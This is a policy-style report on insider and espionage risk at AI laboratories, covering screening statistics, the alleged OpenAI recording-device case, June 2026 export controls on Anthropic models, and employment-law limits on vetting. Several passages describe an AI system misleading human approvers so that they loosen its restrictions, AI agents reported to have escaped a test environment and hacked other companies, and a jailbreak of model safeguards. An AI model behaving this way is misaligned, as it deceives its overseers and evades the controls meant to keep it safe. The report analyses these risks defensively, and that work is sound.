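The formula multiplies the chances of passing each month's check. This is correct only if errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm in January doesn't change the chance of another in February. Real errors probably repeat, because someone who writes bluntly or spends unusually long hours with an AI system may trigger the same alarm every month. In the extreme case, the check flags the same 20 people each time and never the other 376.

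Independence matters just as much for the four captured approvers. Suppose a monthly check flags captured approvers 25 percent of the time. If the results are independent from month to month, each approver has about a 97 percent chance of being flagged within a year. If instead one of the four always looks suspicious and the other three always look normal, the check still flags one in four each month, but after a year it has found only that one person.

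| Flagged at least once in a year | Errors independent | Same people flagged every month |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected approvers (396) | 182 | 20 |
| Captured approvers (4) | 3.9 | 1 |

A company can check for this problem in its own results. If errors were independent, only about one unaffected person would be flagged in both January and February. If the same people kept triggering the alarm, about 20 would be flagged both times. Because almost all of the staff are unaffected, the number of repeated flags roughly shows which case is closer to the truth.

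If errors were independent from month to month, requiring two flags before an investigation would cut the number of unaffected people under suspicion from 182 to about 47, while still catching about 3.4 of the 4 captured approvers on average. If the same people triggered the alarm every month, the requirement would make no difference.

A check that draws out a bigger difference in behaviour between careful and captured approvers would help more than repetition. Suppose the company sends each approver ten planted requests a year, and careful approvers wrongly grant one in ten while captured approvers grant half. Flagging anyone who grants five or more would catch two or three of the captured approvers and, on average, fewer than one of the others. This example uses invented rates and assumes that captured approvers treat every request the same way, but one who refused every doubtful request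 except the one that mattered would pass the audit each year.

### Manipulation and honest changes of mind

Even a perfect measure of changed beliefs would not show why they had changed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

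A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has been a leading advocate of rapid development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

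A company that surveyed its staff in June and again in August might well have found that some had become more willing to slow its work. A foreign agent trying to hold back American AI companies might hope for the same change in opinion. If the security team had treated that willingness as a warning sign, it would have had hundreds of suspects, including people who supervise the team.

The circumstances favour an innocent explanation. The signatories made their request in public and left the decision to the government. The hacking gave people a reason for concern that anyone could examine. Many signatories may have held the same view for years, in which case there was no change to explain. Signing the letter is therefore almost no evidence of manipulation, although somebody could still have manipulated a few of the signatories, since a manipulator can use real events too.

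How a person reached a conclusion is therefore a better test of manipulation than the conclusion itself. Influence is manipulative if it relies on false claims, a hidden purpose or a person's weaknesses, and would lose much of its force if the person understood what was happening. A laboratory that finds an AI system has misled an approver could apply this test by showing them which claims were false and what the system was trying to obtain. The approver could then discuss the question with a colleague who holds the opposite view. One of the studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* similarly told some participants the AI's particular motives before they interacted with it.

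If the approver keeps the new opinion for reasons that hold up after this discussion, the laboratory has little basis for calling it manipulation. However, the laboratory should not rely on the approver's impression of the original conversation, because participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The origin of a person's beliefs also doesn't show whether that person is dangerous. Montes became a spy with opinions she had formed in ordinary classes. An approver deceived by an AI system may have broken no rule and may need only correct information and a temporary break from approving that system's requests. The laboratory should use evidence of manipulation mainly to correct the AI system and review the affected decisions, and should judge the employee by what they did.

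A security team that watches only for opposition to the company will also miss persuasion that makes staff more permissive. An AI system trying to loosen its restrictions would gain more by convincing an approver that the risks are small and the safety checks a waste of time than by turning them against the company. That approver would sign requests quickly and probably get on well with managers. Audits should therefore look as closely at people who have stopped refusing requests as at people who have started to object.

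## The OpenAI recording device and vetting at AI companies

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. The arrest came nine months after a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors in the two cases describe job offers, copied files and secret recordings. These are easier to detect than a change of belief, yet both companies seem to have noticed them late.

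### How OpenAI found the recorder

OpenAI staff found the device on or about September 30, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the criminal complaint. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room with the television to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

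Staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report. The room had no security camera. But according to ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*, cameras elsewhere had shown Alfozan near the room about 12 times in the previous month, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

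OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The complaint alleges that Alfozan entered on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*. Around the same time, security staff found a similar recorder in his bag. ynet reported that he had left the bag unattended in another room, with his wallet and identity card inside.

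OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the first device and trace its origin, then referred the case to the FBI. Agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

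### What prosecutors allege

Much of the complaint relies on computer records. It alleges that before September 28 Alfozan repeatedly asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, the whereabouts of senior executives and meetings with outside partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account to ask how to build, hide and remotely listen to an audio recorder. Investigators link the account to Alfozan's wife but say it shared several identifiers with his own. Some of the prompts allegedly contained the unique network address of the device that OpenAI found.

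The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that prosecutors made broader claims in a November 23 filing. They say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. They say he sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. They also say his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

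If OpenAI is right that the device was behind the television for only two days, it can't have made most of these recordings. If the filing is accurate, Alfozan either used another recorder for weeks or installed this one earlier than OpenAI thought. Either way, the routine check came too late to prevent most of the recording.

Prosecutors also allege that a member of Saudi Arabia's royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, quotes a message from May that said the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100," which prosecutors interpret as agreement. They also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and searched for internal information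 about a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI on September 9.

Some of this contact may be normal for a prominent engineer living abroad. Antena 3 reports that Alfozan hosted a round-table discussion in San Francisco that the minister attended, and that the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. His lawyer says he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government." The defence has portrayed him as an over-curious tinkerer with no malicious intent.

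| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI found a hidden recorder | OpenAI and the Justice Department both say so |
| Alfozan planted it to intercept conversations | Prosecutors have charged him with this; he pleaded not guilty on November 6 |
| He recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings | Prosecutors cite files from his computer; no court has ruled on them |
| He stole trade secrets for Saudi Arabia | He denies it, and prosecutors have not charged him with it |

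The October 27 indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A few days later, it reports, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be true, since having such material doesn't prove that he stole it or gave it to anyone.

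Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody in October because he might flee, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. They were due to argue the motion on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

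### What hiring checks could have shown

An ordinary background check on Alfozan would probably have reassured OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* lists a degree from MIT and five years at Meta, based largely on his LinkedIn profile. In 2023 he became a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh.

A clearance investigator would have asked about the Riyadh firm. OpenAI could have asked too, and still hired him but kept him away from its Saudi business. Some of the alleged messages from the royal may date from before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, but a hiring check doesn't normally include an applicant's private messages.

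Google had even less to find when it hired Ding in 2019, because the Chinese start-up offered him a job later. The Justice Department charged him in 2024, alleging that he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China.

An earlier case at Twitter followed the same pattern. The Justice Department alleged that Saudi officials persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to obtain private data about the kingdom's critics. Both men already worked there when the officials approached them. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received a 42-month sentence. According to Mint, prosecutors said he had been paid hundreds of thousands of dollars.

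A yearly declaration of outside jobs, investments and offers would be more useful against such approaches than a longer investigation before hiring. Honest employees could use it to report an approach. An employee who had secretly taken a second job would have to admit it or lie, and the laboratory could check some answers against company registers and public announcements. The laboratory should not treat every job offer as suspicious, because competitors constantly try to hire its researchers.

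### What monitoring did show

Google's records contained evidence against Ding long before anyone acted on it. According to the indictment, he pasted confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China.

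In December 2023 Google noticed further uploads and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google then learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It searched his older activity only after that, and found the hundreds of earlier uploads. A laboratory could run the same search as soon as it finds one unauthorized transfer, without waiting to verify the employee's explanation.

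At OpenAI, too, most of the known evidence became useful only after staff had a reason to look for it. The cameras recorded Alfozan near the room, but nothing in the public account suggests that this triggered an alarm. An alarm for every employee who walked past a conference room or asked about its capacity would be useless, because both are routine. Repeated questions about executives' meetings with one foreign government, from an engineer with no role in them, would be a stronger signal, though an alarm for such questions might also flag executive assistants and event planners.

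Limiting access may work better here than alarms. NDTV, citing a court filing, reports that Alfozan used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. With an assistant that can search all of a company's messages, one person can find in minutes what once took weeks of asking around. A laboratory can restrict such an assistant to documents that the employee could already open and needs for their work.

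The chatbot records raise a privacy problem specific to AI companies, because the employer may hold questions about health, money or marriage that employees' relatives have asked its chatbot. A company could promise to search relatives' accounts only with specific evidence of a crime and approval from someone outside the security team. Without such a rule, families would have good reason to use a competitor's chatbot.

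### What AI companies are known to do

AI companies have published more about how they protect model weights than about how they screen staff. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to weights and limited how much data could leave the systems that hold them. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that holds weights used in research. These approval requirements are versions of the two-person rule. They would slow down an engineer who tried to copy a model alone, but they would not stop someone from recording a meeting.

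Much less is public about the checks companies make when hiring. OpenAI's statements about Alfozan explain how it caught him but not what it had asked before employing him. Published proposals, such as a draft standard that would match the depth of vetting to a person's access, are not evidence of what companies already do.

Most of what is known about staff training comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint carried. Besides the warnings about spies who offer money or romance, they say OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case cleaners or kitchen staff are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google have reportedly given similar warnings about recruitment approaches. Such training may help employees recognize a stranger with an ulterior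 motive, but Alfozan was allegedly offered a prestigious job in his own country.

The companies are more open about hiring former intelligence officers. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with counterintelligence skills, and a spokesperson said its security team includes specialists in insider risk. The Straits Times reports that most salaries in this field range from $200,000 to about $500,000. These appointments show that the companies take spying seriously, but not how many spies the new staff have found.

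Estimates of the number still at large are mostly guesswork. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told The Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," but he gave no evidence for the ratio. No one can tell from one arrest how many others are still at large, and firms that sell security services benefit if their customers assume the worst.

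### Complaints from former employees

Some former OpenAI employees say the company was slow to act on such risks. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in the report NDTV carried, that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models.

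These sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge whether they left on bad terms or had seen the company's more recent controls. Two former researchers have criticized OpenAI under their own names. Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab," and later shared it with some board members after a hacker stole details about GPT-4. OpenAI fired him in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said his warning to the board was part of the reason, but OpenAI denied this.

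OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security, including against insiders. She said its recent actions showed the program "identifying risks and responding decisively." OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One unnamed person said the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

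A routine check found the recorder and investigators quickly settled on a suspect, which supports part of OpenAI's defence. This doesn't resolve the complaint about wide access, especially if an engineer could learn so much about executives' meetings by asking an internal tool.

Wide access also increases the damage outsiders can do when they take over an honest employee's account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk. Screening would not have helped, since the employees had done nothing wrong. An intruder could have taken less if each account had had access to fewer files.

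### Who screens founders, executives and directors

Executives can do more damage than most engineers because they can grant access, waive rules and fire the people who investigate insiders, and they also get less scrutiny. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive, though this figure is his impression, not a measurement. He said boardrooms sometimes dismiss the idea as far-fetched.

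The subject drew attention when Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. Reuters, in the article carried by The Straits Times, wrote that Nvidia was grappling with reports of two extramarital affairs, one with an alleged Chinese spy. Reuters did not confirm the reports, identify who had made them, or attribute the resignation to them. It also did not report that anyone had blackmailed Huang or obtained secrets from him. His resignation is therefore not evidence that a foreign government coerced him, and the public facts are too limited to show whether screening would have made a difference.

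The general risk doesn't depend on those reports. Suppose a foreign agent learns that the chief executive of an AI company is hiding an affair or a large debt, and threatens to reveal it unless the company gives a certain contractor access to its systems. An ordinary employee could report the threat to the security team. To do the same, the chief executive would have to confess to subordinates and might expect to lose the job, so giving in could seem safer.

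When a company does classified work for the American government, federal rules require its senior manager to hold a clearance at the same level as the company's own. Other executives and directors can go without one if the company formally excludes them from classified information. Such exclusions would protect an AI company less well, because its model weights are not usually classified. A director excluded from government secrets could still help decide who has access to the weights.

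An AI company's independent directors could hire an outside firm to screen the company's leaders, including the directors, and to receive confidential reports of threats against them. The firm should report to a board committee, not to the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. A founder with enough votes to replace the board could still weaken this arrangement, so an outside regulator or auditor might also need to hear about serious concerns.

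Such screening would be intrusive, and candidates for the board might refuse it. It would also do little about gradual persuasion. A chief executive meets foreign ministers, investors and competitors as part of the job, so contacts that would look strange for an engineer seem normal. If one of them slowly convinced the chief executive that sharing a model with a foreign government was right, the chief executive might present the idea to the board as an ordinary business proposal.

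The two-person rule would help here too, as long as the second approval came from someone the chief executive can't dismiss. The company could require a second approval before anyone moves model weights to another organization or switches off monitoring.

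## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic and the limits on screening staff

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest AI models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off their access. Until the department withdrew the requirement on June 30, the government was in effect screening the company's staff by nationality alone. A company that wanted to screen people more carefully would be limited by employment law, which forbids or restricts much of the screening that government programs do.

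### How the controls came and went

Anthropic had released one of the models, Fable 5, to the public that week, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. The other, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organizations could use it. Khawam and Schnabel report that the department's letter required a license to send either model to any country or to release it to any foreign person, even one inside the United States.

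Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, citing The New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

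Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. NDTV reports that Amazon researchers had found they could prompt Fable to reveal flaws in vulnerable software. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

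Officials blamed the company. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles" (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Neither official accused Anthropic's foreign staff of wrongdoing.

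On June 26 the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as Gold reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). Four days later it dropped the license requirement for both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

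National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the government never published the order in the Federal Register. Other companies therefore have little official guidance on what might lead to a similar letter. Khawam and Schnabel write that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at all American laboratories, until the industry objected.

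Later policy has not settled the question. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, but the government had already said it would not enforce that control. The announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, concerned remote access to chips and did not mention foreign staff. The department could still send another letter like the one in June.

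### Deemed exports

The order applied to staff because of a long-standing rule on "deemed exports." Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company that shows restricted designs to a Chinese engineer in California may need a license, just as if it had sent the designs to China. The regulations don't treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. Anthropic's statement used the broader term "foreign national," so the company may have locked out some permanent residents.

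The rule normally applies to particular information. Suppose an employee tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model's answer contains controlled technical information, the company may have exported that information by letting a foreign employee read the answer. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging what staff ask a model and what it answers. A record of who opened which file would not capture controlled information that a model generates on request.

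The June letter restricted the models themselves, so foreign employees could not use them for any task, even correcting spelling. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The article warned that customers might also have to block their own foreign employees from using such models, including through software that sends requests automatically.

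Defence contractors and chip makers manage deemed exports with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. If a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the company applies for a license for that person and keeps them away from the work while it waits. Exceptions are available for nationals of some partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a stricter set of rules for military technology, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

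An AI laboratory could use such a plan to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests while letting them use its models for everything else. The laboratory could also prepare for a sudden order by keeping a current list of who can use each model and ensuring that at least one person the order would not cover can do each essential safety job. The June order concerned a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and may have locked out some of the people who would normally have fixed that weakness.

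### The cost in recruitment

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Khawam and Schnabel cite. This share includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. An export control would not affect either group.

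Khawam and Schnabel also cite the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the research group MacroPolo. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Khawam and Schnabel add that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That seems high, since China has many AI laboratories, and the figure may describe a narrower group. The country where a researcher earned a first degree is also only a rough guide to citizenship.

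Figures for individual companies are scarcer. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved H-1B skilled-worker visas for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left the company or become permanent residents, and the count omits staff on other visas.

If a laboratory with 200 people in covered posts matched the Georgetown figure, about 140 of them would be foreign-born or foreign-educated. If only a quarter of those were foreign persons under export law, a ban would remove 35 people at once. If it instead removed staff at the nuclear program's 1990 rate, the laboratory would lose about six a year.

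There is little evidence that the June order drove people away. NDTV describes confusion and worry at Anthropic, where one worker asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The workers it quotes asked what the problem was and what would happen to the company, but none said they were leaving. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that similar actions could damage its reputation with current and future employees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the government might target its employees' visas because of the company's positions on AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not establish that officials have done so. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,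 so these warnings don't show whether anyone resigned or refused an offer.

Anthropic could estimate the effect from its own records by comparing how often foreign candidates accepted its offers before and after June 12, then subtracting any change among American candidates. Other AI companies would make a poor comparison because the letter alarmed the whole industry, according to a report cited by Khawam and Schnabel. Even a clear fall in foreign acceptances might have other causes, since foreign workers also faced closer reviews of their social media and a disputed $100,000 visa fee.

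### Nationality, contacts and conduct

Supporters of restrictions argue that a foreign employee can do serious damage without stealing a model. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, said in Mint's *AI national security threat* that information about a company's research and partners is valuable too. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, pointed to the alleged bugging of OpenAI as a sign of how far people will go. He did not say a foreign state was behind it.

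A better argument for considering nationality is that a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people, particularly those with parents or children still in the country. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company can't interview a Chinese applicant's old neighbours or count on honest police records from Beijing, so individual vetting may be least reliable in the cases where the risk is greatest.

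But nationality is a poor test for spying, even if foreigners are much more likely to be spies. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, including 3,000 foreigners and 10 spies, and foreign employees are five times as likely as Americans to be spies. About seven of the spies would be foreign and three American. Banning the foreign employees would exclude about 440 people for every spy removed and leave the three American spies in place. The suspicious polygraph setting described earlier flagged about 200 people for every spy it caught. These numbers are invented, but the ban would look better only if foreign employees were far more likely to be spies than assumed here.

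Two recent cases show what a nationality rule can miss. Mint reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, was a lawful permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, an American citizen, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned.

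The alternative is to judge each person's contacts and conduct. Under one section of the arms regulations, nationality alone does not bar access to military technology. The section allows certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Khawam and Schnabel want American agencies to decide most cases involving AI on the basis of a person's contacts and conduct. Such a review could have covered Alfozan's Saudi ties even though he was a permanent resident.

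A contacts review can still end up screening people by nationality. A researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national, and so do most of her Chinese colleagues. To avoid this, the laboratory would need to ask whether anyone had used the relationship to seek information or apply pressure. Neither a contacts review nor a nationality test would detect gradual persuasion by an American friend or an AI system.

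### What a private employer in California may do

The Supreme Court has let the federal government ask its contract workers intrusive background questions, but a private laboratory in California must follow federal and state employment law.

**Confidential background reports.** A government investigator can write an assessment that the applicant never sees. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. The employer doesn't have to give advance notice if it suspects the person of wrongdoing. Most of the act doesn't apply to a company's own investigators, although they must usually hand over copies of any public records they collect. A laboratory with counterintelligence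 staff could therefore do much of the investigating itself. It would still have to consider the state's general privacy law, which lets employees ask large companies what personal information the companies hold about them.

**Polygraph tests.** The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test, so a laboratory can't copy the nuclear program's random polygraphs. An exemption allows a polygraph during an investigation of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and explain them in writing. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss anyone for refusing or failing the test without other evidence. Government agencies may also test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence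 purposes, but the contractors can't use that exemption themselves. The act also covers other devices that judge honesty, so using software that claims to detect lies from a person's voice could violate it.

**Medical and psychological reviews.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before offering someone a job. After making an offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job takes one. California also requires the examination to be relevant to the job. To examine a current employee, the employer needs a job-related reason that amounts to business necessity, usually evidence that the particular person can't do the job or can't work safely. Yearly psychological interviews like the Energy Department's would be hard to justify under this standard. Police and fire departments can sometimes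 require regular examinations because of the danger to the public. An AI laboratory might argue that a few of its posts are similar, but a court might not agree.

Clearances generally require American citizenship, but federal immigration law stops most private employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. People on temporary visas don't have that protection, but a rule that excluded only Chinese staff could break the separate ban on discrimination by national origin. California's civil rights rules also restrict discrimination based on immigration status. Employers may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Anthropic could rely on the June order while it lasted, but a company that kept such a ban voluntarily would lose that defence. Even employers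 with real export duties can face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks imposed extra requirements on permanent residents.

**Tests of allegiance.** California's Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence them by threatening dismissal. Courts have read this to cover support for causes as well as parties and elections, and the code does not exempt sensitive posts. A laboratory would therefore take a serious legal risk if it removed an approver for signing the "Pacing the Frontier" statement or campaigning for the rights of AI systems. It could still dismiss someone for copying model weights or secretly taking instructions from outsiders. A 2025 state law also protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

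This last restriction matters most for gradual persuasion, because a change in someone's convictions is often a change in their politics. A laboratory would be safer auditing whether an approver's decisions were sound than asking what the approver now believed.

California also restricts several smaller parts of a government-style check:

| Check | General rule in California | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
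| Credit report | Employers can't use one for most jobs | Managers, and posts with access to trade secrets |
| Criminal record | Employers can't ask before a conditional job offer, and must assess each case individually | Posts for which another law requires the check |
| Past cannabis use | Employers can't ask about it or penalize use away from work | Posts that require a federal background investigation or clearance |
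| Personal social media | Employers can't demand access | Investigations of suspected misconduct |

The exception for trade secrets would probably allow credit checks on people who can copy model weights. A laboratory that does no classified work would benefit little from the exception for cannabis.

### Britain and the European Union

British law treats nationality as part of race, so rejecting all Chinese citizens would normally be direct discrimination. But the Equality Act 2010 allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security, and it lets employers ask about health before a job offer when vetting applicants for national security purposes. Californian employers have no exemption this broad.

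Britain also protects philosophical beliefs. In 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief about climate change could qualify. A sincere and serious belief that AI systems deserve moral consideration might qualify too, though an employer could still discipline someone who sabotaged a project because of it.

EU data protection law restricts the files that a laboratory could keep on its staff. Data on health, political opinions and philosophical beliefs fall into a special category that employers may process only on limited grounds, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their jobs are at stake. Employers may process criminal records only where the law authorizes it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. British data protection law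 is similar to the EU's. A laboratory with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris could more easily apply a single standard across them for approving access to model weights than for investigating staff.

### Overriding state law for a few posts

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override California's investigative-reporting law, and similar laws elsewhere, for a narrowly defined set of sensitive AI posts. Congress would override only the procedural requirements that get in the way of screening and keep the other protections. They cite Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told senators that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

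His concern is reasonable. A report might reveal who informed on a suspect or which contacts investigators had discovered, and Ana Montes used a privacy law to get her own security file on Cuba's behalf. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. An engineer whom investigators have confused with someone of the same name can't correct the error without seeing it, and Oppenheimer's lawyers struggled to answer evidence the government withheld from them.

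The change would also achieve less than its supporters might expect. California already waives advance notice when an employer suspects wrongdoing, and most of the law does not apply to a company's own investigators. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to get permission before buying a background report, and generally to give an applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Its national security exception covers federal agencies but not private companies, so Congress would have to amend that act as well to solve the problem Lyons described. The limits on polygraphs, medical questions and citizenship discrimination are also partly federal, so overriding state law would not remove them.

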